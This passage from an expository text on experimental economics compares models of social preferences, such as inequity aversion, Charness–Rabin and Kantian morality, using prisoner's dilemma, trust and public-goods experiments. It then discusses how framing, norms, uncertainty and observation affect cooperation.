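| Always cooperates | 9% | 78% | 61% | 19% |
| Cooperates only with defectors | 6% | 17% | 27% | 39% |

A model fit a student if all three of her choices were optimal under it, given her own guesses about the others. For each model, Miettinen and colleagues chose the parameter values that fit the most students, using the same values for all students who made the same three choices. Each choice was yes-or-no, so there were eight possible groups.

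| Model | Free parameters | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 28% |
| Altruism | 1 | 44% |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 60% |
| Charness–Rabin without reciprocity | 2 | 82% |
| Charness–Rabin with reciprocity | 3 | 83% |
| Kantian morality | 1 | 83% |

The altruism model does badly because it can't explain any of the conditional cooperators. At these payoffs, returning cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 20 units and raises the other player's by 25, so an altruist will do it only if a, the weight on the other player's payoff, is at least 0.8. Cooperating with a defector lowers the player's own payoff by 5 and raises the other's by 40, which requires an a of only 0.125. Anyone altruistic enough to return cooperation would therefore also cooperate with defectors, but 36 of the 45 students who returned cooperation did not.

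Inequity aversion can't explain the 15 students who cooperated with a defector, since they made themselves poorer and the other player much richer, but this accounts for only part of its disadvantage against the Charness–Rabin model. With two players, inequity aversion and the Charness–Rabin model without reciprocity are the same formula with different limits on the weights. Without any limits, either would have a hit rate of 95 percent. If α no longer has to be at least as large as β, the hit rate for inequity aversion rises from 60 to 79 percent, close to the Charness–Rabin figure. Most of the gap therefore comes from that requirement, which Nunnari and Pozzi's collection of estimates had already made doubtful. The models' more basic disagreement, over whether people who are behind want the richer player to have more or less, makes little difference here.

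### Penalising permissive models

The Kantian model had one of the highest hit rates, but it also allowed the most outcomes. In 1983, Reinhard Selten and Wilhelm Krischker proposed correcting for this by subtracting the share of possible outcomes that a model allows from its hit rate. In this experiment, the possible outcomes are the combinations of choices and beliefs that a student could have reported. A model that allows all of them scores 100 − 100 = 0, the same as a model that allows none and is always wrong.

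Miettinen and colleagues had chosen the parameters for the eight groups to maximise hits rather than this difference. For a fairer comparison, they divided the students into four groups by their replies as second movers, which made the two goals equivalent. They also calculated the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), a standard measure (lower is better) that allows for random errors and penalises each free parameter.

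| Model | Outcomes allowed, eight groups | Hit rate minus outcomes allowed, four groups | BIC, four groups | BIC, same preferences for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 12% | 16 | 316 | 393 |
| Altruism | 39% | 2 | 323 | 398 |
| Inequity aversion | 28% | 28 | 263 | 361 |
| Charness–Rabin without reciprocity | 44% | 26 | 208 | 371 |
| Charness–Rabin with reciprocity | 47% | 26 | 218 | 377 |
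| Kantian morality | 55% | 33 | 289 | 398 |

A different model scores best in each of the last three columns. Kantian morality comes first when models are penalized for allowing too many outcomes, the Charness–Rabin model when there are four groups with their own preferences, and inequity aversion when everyone has the same preferences. Reciprocity adds almost nothing, but this game is a poor test of it, since a defector is both unkind and about to be richer than anyone who helps him. Altruism clearly does worst. It scores barely better than a model that allows every outcome, and worse than pure self-interest on both versions of the BIC.

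The order of the other models is weak evidence because it comes from 96 people playing one game. Miettinen and colleagues also weakened their method by grouping people according to the choices that the models had to explain, then picking the best parameters for each group. Some of the resulting values are hard to believe. Mutual cooperation gives the two players 60 units in total and exploitation gives them 55, so a Kantian sees only a small gain in everyone returning cooperation, and he returns it himself only if his κ is at least 0.8. The model explains all 33 conditional cooperators who cooperated as first movers, but only by assuming that they cared at least four times as much about an imaginary payoff as about the real one.

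### How beliefs can rescue or mislead a model

Conditional cooperators were three times as likely to cooperate when moving first as students who always defected when moving second. This is hard to explain by inequity aversion if first movers have correct beliefs about how second movers respond. Forty-seven percent of second movers returned cooperation and 16 percent cooperated with a defector, so a first mover earned an average of 16.7 units by cooperating and 16.3 by defecting. A selfish person who knew this would slightly prefer to cooperate. An inequity-averse person would also dislike the risk of being exploited, and so should cooperate less often than the selfish person.

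The students' own guesses about second movers explain much of the puzzle. A student with α = β = 4/9, the smallest β that makes a second mover return cooperation at these payoffs, would defect as first mover if her beliefs were correct. Given how often second movers actually cooperated with defectors, she would cooperate only if at least 62.5 percent of second movers returned cooperation, and only 47 percent did. But the average conditional cooperator expected 67 percent to return cooperation and only 12 percent to cooperate with a defector. With those beliefs, the threshold falls to 61 percent, so she would cooperate. Inequity aversion with stated beliefs correctly predicted the first move of 60 of the 81 students who either cooperated conditionally or always defected.

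Psychologists call the tendency to think that others behave like oneself the *false consensus effect*. Miettinen and colleagues estimated that a student's belief about second movers was roughly

0.53 × true rate + 0.27 × own choice in the same position + 0.19 × optimism,

where own choice is 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and optimism is larger when the student would gain more from the other's cooperation. Other things being equal, someone who would return cooperation thus expected 27 percentage points more of it than someone who wouldn't. Optimism may explain why the students who always defected expected 21 percent of others to cooperate with a defector, which none of them would have done themselves.

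The average guesses, 49 and 20 percent, were close to the true rates, but the averages alone don't show the differences in beliefs that reconcile the model with the data.

But stated beliefs can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The students stated their beliefs after making their choices, so someone who cooperated for another reason, or for no particular reason, may have reported a high expectation because it made her choice look sensible. Her choice would then count as a correct prediction for inequity aversion even though the belief played no part in it. Schneider and Shields also found that beliefs were correlated with social preferences in their experiment, so it is hard to tell whether a generous person cooperates because she is generous or because she expects generosity from others.

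### Estimating morality and inequity aversion together

People may have several of these motives at once, and it takes more than one game to separate them. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, had 136 participants at Tilburg University play 18 games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six small ultimatum games and six trust games. In every game, participants chose for both roles and stated their beliefs about others. The researchers paid them for their choices in one game and for their beliefs in another, to discourage them from using their stated beliefs to insure against a bad result.

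One of the trust games shows how such a design can detect Kantian morality. The first mover either ends the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or invests. The second mover can then share, so that both earn R, or keep the money, which gives the first mover 10 and the second mover 90. Suppose the first mover is certain that the second mover will keep it. If he cares only about what the players actually receive, R shouldn't affect his choice, because nobody will receive it. But if he is a Kantian who would share in the other role, R is what he would earn if everyone behaved like him. Assuming he doesn't mind earning less than the other player, he invests if κ is at least one third when R is 50, and at least one fifth when R is 70.

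Van Leeuwen and Alger dropped 24 participants whose choices gave extreme estimates and fitted the model to the other 112, first as if everyone had the same preferences and then with two or three types of people. The first four columns of numbers below are their estimates. The last two follow from adding the Kantian motive to the earlier condition for an inequity-averse player in a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma. He cooperates if

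κb + (b + c)[pβ − (1 − p)α] ≥ c.

They show how likely he must think it is that the other player will cooperate when b/c = 3.

| | Share | α | β | κ | Belief needed | Belief needed if κ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the same | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 84% | Never cooperates |
| Three types: inequity-averse | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 77% | 96% |
| Three types: dislikes being ahead | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 31% | 54% |
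| Three types: dislikes being behind | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 | Never cooperates | Never cooperates |

A κ of about 0.1 is far below the 0.8 that the Kantian model needed in Zurich. By itself, it would produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma only if b were at least ten times c. Combined with a dislike of being ahead, it would let an inequity-averse player cooperate with about 20 percentage points less confidence that the other player will too. Even then, only the smallest type would cooperate with ordinary beliefs.

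None of the three types is purely selfish, but when Van Leeuwen and Alger looked for the simplest adequate model for each person, self-interest alone was best for 21 of the 112. The best model included β for 77 people and κ for 21. Van Leeuwen and Alger warn that 18 games give little statistical power to reject self-interest for an individual, so some of the 21 people classed as self-interested may have other motives.

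The estimates also depend on assumptions about risk. Someone who offers an equal split in an ultimatum game may dislike being ahead, or may fear that the responder will reject a lower offer. The figures above come from a model in which people don't mind risk, so β includes some of this caution. When Van Leeuwen and Alger instead assumed a common form of risk aversion, the model fitted better, κ doubled to 0.20 and β fell from 0.24 to −0.01. A β this close to zero would mean that the average participant doesn't mind being ahead, which seems too strong, since people also give money away in dictator games, where nobody can reject an offer. Still, researchers who estimate β from games with risky choices probably overstate it.

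The results also changed when van Leeuwen and Alger replaced each person's stated beliefs with the true frequencies of other players' choices. The model fitted worse, and one type of participant, which had seemed to dislike earning less than others and to be mildly moral, now looked spiteful and strongly moral, although the choices were the same. Using the wrong beliefs in a test can therefore lead researchers to infer motives that people don't have.

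### The same people in different games

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested directly whether a person's α and β carry over between games. They had students at Royal Holloway, none of them economists, play four two-person games without learning any results between games, and analysed the 61 whose choices gave clear estimates. They estimated each student's α from the lowest offer she would accept in an ultimatum game. To estimate β, they had her choose repeatedly between £20 for herself with nothing for the other person and an equal amount for both, ranging from nothing to £20 each. Someone who switches to equality at about £12 each has a β of 1 − 12/20 = 0.4.

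In the public-goods game, each player had £10 and m was 0.7, so inequity aversion predicts that nobody with a β below 0.3 would contribute. Twenty students had a β that low, and 17 students contributed nothing. These were mostly not the same students, so inequity aversion seems to predict behaviour well for the group but not for individuals.

| | Contributed nothing | Contributed something |
|---|---|---|
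| β below 0.3 | 7 | 13 |
| β above 0.3 | 10 | 31 |

Almost two thirds of the students who were predicted to contribute nothing gave something. The model's predictions for individuals were also often wrong in the ultimatum game. It predicted that the 33 students with a β above 0.5 would offer half, and a similar number, 29, did. But only 18 of those 29 had a β above 0.5, and the other 11 were among the 26 students with a lower β. In both games the errors about individuals largely cancelled out in the total, so a researcher who had measured β in one group and contributions in another would have concluded that the model predicted well.

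The joint distribution of the two weights also differed from the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. They expected people with a high α to have a high β, but the correlation was −0.03, and 23 of the 61 students had an α below their β. The model fit no better under the assumption that students' beliefs were correct. If everyone had known the true distribution of α and β, the model predicts that nobody would have contributed to the public good, yet 44 did.

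Blanco and colleagues concluded that inequity aversion captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. For example, an angry responder and a generous dictator can both look inequity-averse but be different people. Another possible reason for the weak results is noise. Each student played each game once, and if students' choices vary from day to day, β would predict contributions poorly even if the theory were true. In the table, 76 percent of the high-β students contributed, against 65 percent of the others. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but detecting it reliably would require several hundred people.

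Preferences predict behaviour better when they are estimated from more of each person's choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each participant's preferences from 17 games and used them to predict her choices in the eighteenth. Random guessing would be right 21 percent of the time, while a model of self-interest was right 49 percent of the time and a model with α and β 55 percent. Adding κ improved this by only 0.3 percentage points, whereas adding reciprocity raised it to 59 percent. Kantian morality helped to fit existing choices much more than to predict new ones, at least when the researchers assumed that people don't mind risk. When they allowed for risk aversion, it clearly improved predictions in the models with one or two types.

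The gain from reciprocity is also odd, because for one type the estimates imply that people care less about being ahead of someone who has treated them well. Charness and Rabin similarly found that participants were no more generous after a kind move. The extra parameters may predict well because they pick up some regularity other than gratitude in how people respond to a first move.

A few types of preferences seem to predict people's behavior about as well as a separate set for each person. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) found three types that were stable over time: strong altruists, moderate altruists and people who dislike being behind. In a 2016 version of the paper, they reported that knowing someone's type substantially improved predictions of what she would do in additional games, and that estimating her preferences individually added little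 or nothing. Individual estimates use more information about a person but also pick up more of her mistakes.

Results from the broad Swiss samples described earlier support the same conclusion. Fehr and colleagues compared their three types, a simple theory of how people value each other's money, with a more flexible machine-learning algorithm trained on the same choices. The algorithm reproduced at least 97 percent of the choices it had learned from, but it predicted only 28 to 33 percent of new ones, less than half as many as the three types did. The new decisions were still divisions of money between two people, so this result doesn't show that the types can predict cooperation.

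Hedegaard and co-authors (2021) studied a large and varied sample of Danes in experiments spread over more than a year. People who were generous when they were ahead contributed more to a public good and were more trustworthy in a trust game. Distributional preferences predicted behaviour better than any other personal characteristic the researchers measured. Blanco and colleagues had looked for the same relationship between β and contributions among 61 students. It appears to be real, but too weak to show up reliably in a small sample or to predict with much confidence what any one person will contribute.

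## Effects of framing, norms and observation

If a player cares only about how much money each person ends up with, he should make the same choice whenever the payoffs and his beliefs are the same, regardless of what the experimenter calls the game or who is watching. Fitting models to choices over more sets of payoffs can't test this assumption, so experimenters have kept the payoffs constant and changed something else. If cooperation then changes, either people's beliefs have changed too or they care about more than the payoffs.

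### When the other's choice is unknown

Suppose that a player gains G in utility by cooperating instead of defecting if the other player cooperates, and H if the other defects. When he thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, his expected gain from cooperating is

pG + (1 − p)H.

This is a weighted average of G and H, so it can't be positive if both are negative. Someone who would defect against a known cooperator and also against a known defector should therefore defect when he doesn't know the other's choice, whatever he believes about it. For example, with b = 30, c = 10, ρ = 0.2 and σ = 0, G is −2 cents and H is −10 cents, so the average is at most −2 cents for any p. The proof covers every fixed preference over payoffs, selfish or not. The result is a case of Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*: a person who prefers an option if some event happens, and also if it doesn't,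 should prefer that option without knowing whether the event will happen.

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that many people violate this principle. Their participants played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each supposedly against a different student. They cooperated 3 percent of the time when they learned before choosing that the other student had defected, 16 percent when they learned that the other had cooperated, and 37 percent when they didn't know.

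Some of that 37 percent may be consistent, because it may include conditional cooperators who expected cooperation. But at most 3 + 16 = 19 percent of choices can come from people who would have cooperated in at least one of the two known cases, so at least 18 percent must come from people who would have defected in both. If everyone who cooperates with a defector would also cooperate with a cooperator, that minimum rises to 37 − 16 = 21 percent.

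Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, collected the rates from this experiment and four later ones by Croson, Li and Taplin, Busemeyer and co-authors, and Hristova and Grinberg. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, have since added another experiment. The table gives the percentage who cooperated, and the last two columns show the results of the calculation above.

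| Experiment | Other defected | Other cooperated | Unknown | Minimum inconsistent | Minimum if nobody helps only defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 | 18 | 21 |
| Croson | 33 | 68 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Li and Taplin | 18 | 23 | 28 | 0 | 5 |
| Busemeyer and co-authors | 9 | 16 | 34 | 9 | 18 |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 3 | 7 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Xin and colleagues | 20 | 30 | 36 | 0 | 6 |

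Cooperation was highest in the unknown case in all six rows, but usually by only a few points. Li and Taplin's figures average seven experiments, and the unknown case had the most cooperation in four of them, according to the separate results in *Brainwave Phase Stability*. In *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (1999), Croson used players' own guesses about the other's choice instead of giving them information. The last two columns are minimums, since they assume that every conditional cooperator is confident enough to cooperate without information. Even so, Shafir and Tversky's original result looks unusually large. Schneider and Shields, as described earlier, found slightly more cooperation overall when players knew the other's choice than when they didn't.

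Psychologists often describe the effect as a breach of the laws of probability, because the rate in the unknown case should lie between the two known rates. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, point out that this assumes every uninformed player is certain of what the other will do. They prove that if players can have intermediate expectations, any three rates between 0 and 100 percent are compatible with ordinary probability. But this doesn't show that fixed preferences can explain the effect, because their proof allows people with intermediate expectations to cooperate at any rate, whereas a player who maximises expected utility has to average G and H.

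Shafir and Tversky explained the effect by suggesting that people facing uncertainty don't think through each possibility, and so don't notice that they would defect in both. Random logit errors could produce the effect only if people made more of them when they didn't know the other player's choice. Translucency explains it differently, since a player who thinks his own choice can influence the other's doesn't have a single p. The proof doesn't strictly apply to Kantian players either, because they also weigh an imaginary outcome.

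Xin and colleagues looked for the cause in response times. Their 72 students each played 150 rounds, 50 in each condition, and a statistical model separated each student's initial leaning from the preference that built up while deciding. Students initially leaned towards cooperation equally when the other player had cooperated and when that player's choice was unknown. The preference for defecting that built up was weaker when the choice was unknown than in either known case, which fits the idea that people don't follow the reasoning through. However, the opponents didn't exist, and the researchers excluded 19 of the original 91 students for answering unusually fast or unusually consistently. Someone who always defects is very consistent and chooses the same way in every condition, so these exclusions may have exaggerated the effect.

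If Shafir and Tversky are right, the strategy method may understate how much players would cooperate when choosing at the same time as the others, because it makes them consider every case separately.

### The name of the game

*Framing* means describing the same decision in different ways. In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported experiments in which American students and Israeli pilots played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. In the first round, about a third of the students cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game. People who knew the players, such as the pilots' instructors, had predicted who would cooperate. Their predictions were useless, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

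This doesn't yet contradict fixed preferences, because a name can change what players expect of each other. A player with the average weights that Charness and Rabin estimated cooperates at b/c = 3 if p is at least 57 percent. If the word "Community" raises his p from 50 to 65 percent, he switches from defecting to cooperating, even though he cares about the other player as much as before. The name helps players coordinate on one of two equilibria. It would not have this effect on selfish players or simple altruists, because their choices don't depend on p.

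In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested whether a game's name affects cooperation through beliefs or preferences. When the players moved simultaneously, they cooperated more if the game was called the Community Game than if it was called the Stock Market Game. The difference disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own action, so that she could not use the name to predict what the other would choose. It also disappeared when the players moved one after the other. The second mover already knew what the first had done, but the name should still have affected her if it made people want to cooperate.

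The dictator game offers a similar test, since the recipient makes no choice for the dictator to predict. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) used it for this reason in *Do People Care about Social Context?* According to *Investigating Dishonesty*, they found that dictators didn't respond to the frame. *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?* cites a dozen studies in which names affected behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma and three in which they didn't, but reports agreement that names don't matter in the dictator game.

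However, the effect of a game's name can reverse. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found that people contributed more in a repeated sequential dilemma when it was called the Wall Street game than when it was called the Community game. The difference disappeared after adjusting for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. This supports the belief-based explanation, but less strongly than Ellingsen and colleagues' experiments do, because people may adjust the beliefs they report to fit their choices.

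Beliefs may not fully explain framing effects. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* found mixed effects of framing in a series of public-goods games, and that the frame changed how strongly both preferences and beliefs predicted contributions. Moral names for the two choices also seem to increase cooperation most when players fear punishment. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, they raised cooperation in an experiment where partners punished defectors, but not in one where players faced no punishment.

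### Giving and taking

A different kind of framing is harder to explain by beliefs. In a *maintenance* game, the tokens are already in the common pool and players decide how many to take out. With four players and m = 0.4, the pool starts with 80 tokens and each player may withdraw up to 20. Someone who withdraws w tokens earns

π = w + 0.4 × (80 − total withdrawals).

Leaving 20 − w tokens in the pool gives everyone the same payoffs as contributing 20 − w tokens in the standard game. If all four players leave 10 tokens, each earns 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26, just as they would by contributing 10.

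Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the tragedies of maintaining and providing the commons*, found that very low cooperation was more common when people had to maintain a public good than when they had to create one. People often prefer to leave things as they are, which would suggest the opposite. The same researchers repeated the one-shot experiment with 704 American online workers in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods* (2022). Participants contributed 52 percent of their tokens when they could give to the pool, but left only 39 percent in it when they could take from it.

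The researchers also used the strategy method, in which players don't have to guess what others will do. The maintenance game still had fewer conditional cooperators and more free riders. Pessimism about others can't explain this, so the frame must have changed either what people wanted or how well they understood the game.

Misunderstanding is a serious possibility, since Fosgaard and Wengström report that people understand the two versions differently. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia therefore asked 696 students who had already passed the usual ten questions eight more about the incentives, and paid them for correct answers. The students made different mistakes in the two games, but adjusting for these mistakes didn't remove the difference in conditional cooperation. This is the best evidence in this section against fixed preferences over payoffs, although eight questions may not detect every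 misunderstanding.

In a separate survey, people also judged the kindness of the same level of cooperation differently in the two games. If a person feels less grateful for a token someone leaves than for one someone gives, she will return less. Rabin's definition of reciprocity doesn't cover this, because his kindness function depends only on the payoffs a player could have given the other, and these are identical in both games. To explain the result, a theory of reciprocity needs a starting point from which people judge gains and losses.

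### Norm-based models

Another approach makes utility depend on how appropriate people think an act is. In its simplest form,

U = π + γN(act),

where N is the shared rating of the act, from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate, and γ is how much money the player would give up for one point on this scale. In the prisoner's dilemma he cooperates if γ times the difference between the ratings of cooperating and defecting is at least c.

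Suppose γ is 8 cents and c is 10 cents. If people rate cooperating at 0.8 and defecting at −0.7, the difference is worth 8 × 1.5 = 12 cents, and a player cooperates. If another description of the game makes defecting seem less bad, at −0.2, the difference is worth 8 cents and he defects, even though his preferences and the payoffs haven't changed. The model also produces conditional cooperation if people think it acceptable to defect on a defector.

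A theory like this could explain any behaviour if economists chose the ratings to fit it. Krupka and Weber (2013) therefore measured the ratings separately. They described a decision to participants, asked how socially appropriate each possible act was, and paid those whose answer matched the most common one. This gave participants a reason to report what they thought others would consider appropriate instead of their private opinion. Other people then made the actual decision.

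Krupka and Weber applied the method to variants of the dictator game that are hard to explain by preferences over payoffs. In several experiments, dictators who could also take money from the recipient gave less than dictators who could only give. Someone who cares only about payoffs and prefers giving $2 to giving nothing should still prefer it when he can also take $1. But giving nothing may look stingy when it is the least generous option, and quite decent when he could have taken money. A simple model combining money with the ratings predicted how behaviour changed between the variants.

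Norms may also explain why some frames do affect dictators. In *Rhetoric matters* (2019), Chang, Chen and Krupka described dictator games to participants either neutrally or in the language of taxation. Dictators responded to the tax frame, and the paper argued that frames change behaviour by evoking norms. The results of Dreber and colleagues don't contradict this if renaming a dictator game doesn't change what people consider appropriate.

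The unknown-choice effect remains a problem for explanations based on norms. If people's rating of defection when the other's choice is unknown is an average of their ratings in the two known cases, the earlier proof also applies to norms. To explain the effect, people would have to think defection is less acceptable when they don't know the other's choice than when they know the other has cooperated, which seems unlikely.

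Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016) measured γ, how much a person cares about following rules, instead of N. Participants guided a figure along a road with several traffic lights. The stated rule was to wait for green, but participants lost money every second they waited, and there was no penalty for walking through a red light. The researchers used waiting time as the measure of γ. They then grouped people with similar waiting times, without telling them so, and had them play a repeated public-goods game. The groups of rule-followers sustained cooperation, while contributions fell in the groups of rule-breakers.

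Waiting at a red light helped nobody, so neither altruism nor inequity aversion explains it. But the task can't show that the people who waited cooperate because of a norm. They may care little about small sums of money or want to please the experimenter, and either would also lead them to contribute more.

*Why people follow rules* (2025), by Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, shows how common this behaviour is. In online experiments with about 14,000 participants, 55 to 70 percent followed an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves, although they acted alone and anonymously and breaking the rule harmed nobody. Participants generally expected others to follow the rule and thought that people should. An experimenter who describes contributing as the thing to do could therefore raise contributions even among people with no social preferences.

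### Being observed

Almost all the experiments so far were anonymous. Rege and Telle (2004) compared private contributions to a one-shot public good with contributions made in front of the other participants. Average contributions rose from 34 to 68 percent of the endowment when they were public. The monetary payoffs were the same in both conditions, and there were no later rounds in which participants could benefit from a good reputation.

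Fehr and Charness distinguish caring about others' payoffs from caring about how others perceive oneself, which they call *social image*. A player who values approval may contribute in public even if he does not care how his contribution affects the group. Self-interest could also raise public contributions, because participants in the same room may meet again outside the laboratory. Observation can also raise contributions through beliefs, since a conditional cooperator who expects others to give more in public has a reason to do the same.

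The mere feeling of being watched probably doesn't have much effect. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which pictures of eyes made people contribute more to public goods and litter less, and suggest that the eyes made people feel more translucent. But two meta-analyses by Northover et al. (2017) found no overall effect of such pictures on generosity.

Cooperation isn't always high even when real people are watching. *A Public Dilemma* analyses a prisoner's dilemma played for large sums on a television show, where contestants cooperated only 40 percent of the time. That rate is within the range found in anonymous games, and below the 50 percent that the paper calculates inequity aversion would need to sustain cooperation. Because contestants' choices were unrelated to their opponent's characteristics or promises, the paper suggests that reputation also mattered. The large stakes may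 have offset the effect of the audience, or viewers may not think badly of someone who defects on a game show.

### Can norms change the weights?

Most of these results are consistent with social preferences if norms determine how much weight people put on others' payoffs, with ρ and σ higher when the norm is to be generous. A lower ρ in the maintenance game would explain why fewer people cooperate conditionally when taking. Fehr and Charness list how social norms relate to social preferences as an open question.

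If this defence lets the weights take new values in every frame, economists can learn little about one game from estimates made in another, and they can fit the model to any result after the fact. Such shifts in the weights may partly explain the weak relation between β and contributions in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues.

The two explanations make different predictions when b changes. If norms set the weight ρ that a player puts on the other player's money, raising b should increase cooperation within every frame, because it lowers the threshold c/(b + c) that ρ must reach. In the norm-based model, b matters only if it changes how appropriate people think cooperation is. Researchers could have people rate the appropriateness of cooperation at several values of b. If cooperation rises with b in games where the ratings don't, people must be weighing the other player's money. In Goeree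 and colleagues' experiment, students gave more when their tokens were worth more to others, but the experiment didn't measure whether they also thought giving was more appropriate when it did more good.

A second test would have participants make a separate choice about how to divide money with their group, under the same frame. If describing a public good as something to maintain makes people care less about their group, they should also divide the money less generously. If the description only makes withdrawing tokens seem more acceptable, their generosity should not change.

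Appropriateness ratings alone can't separate the effect of norms from that of social preferences, because people who dislike inequality or care about the poorest may rate an act as appropriate for that reason. Experimenters would need to change the norm independently, for example by telling randomly chosen participants how a strict or a lenient group had rated the same acts. They would also have to record what participants then expect others to do, since what people approve of is also evidence of how they are likely to behave.
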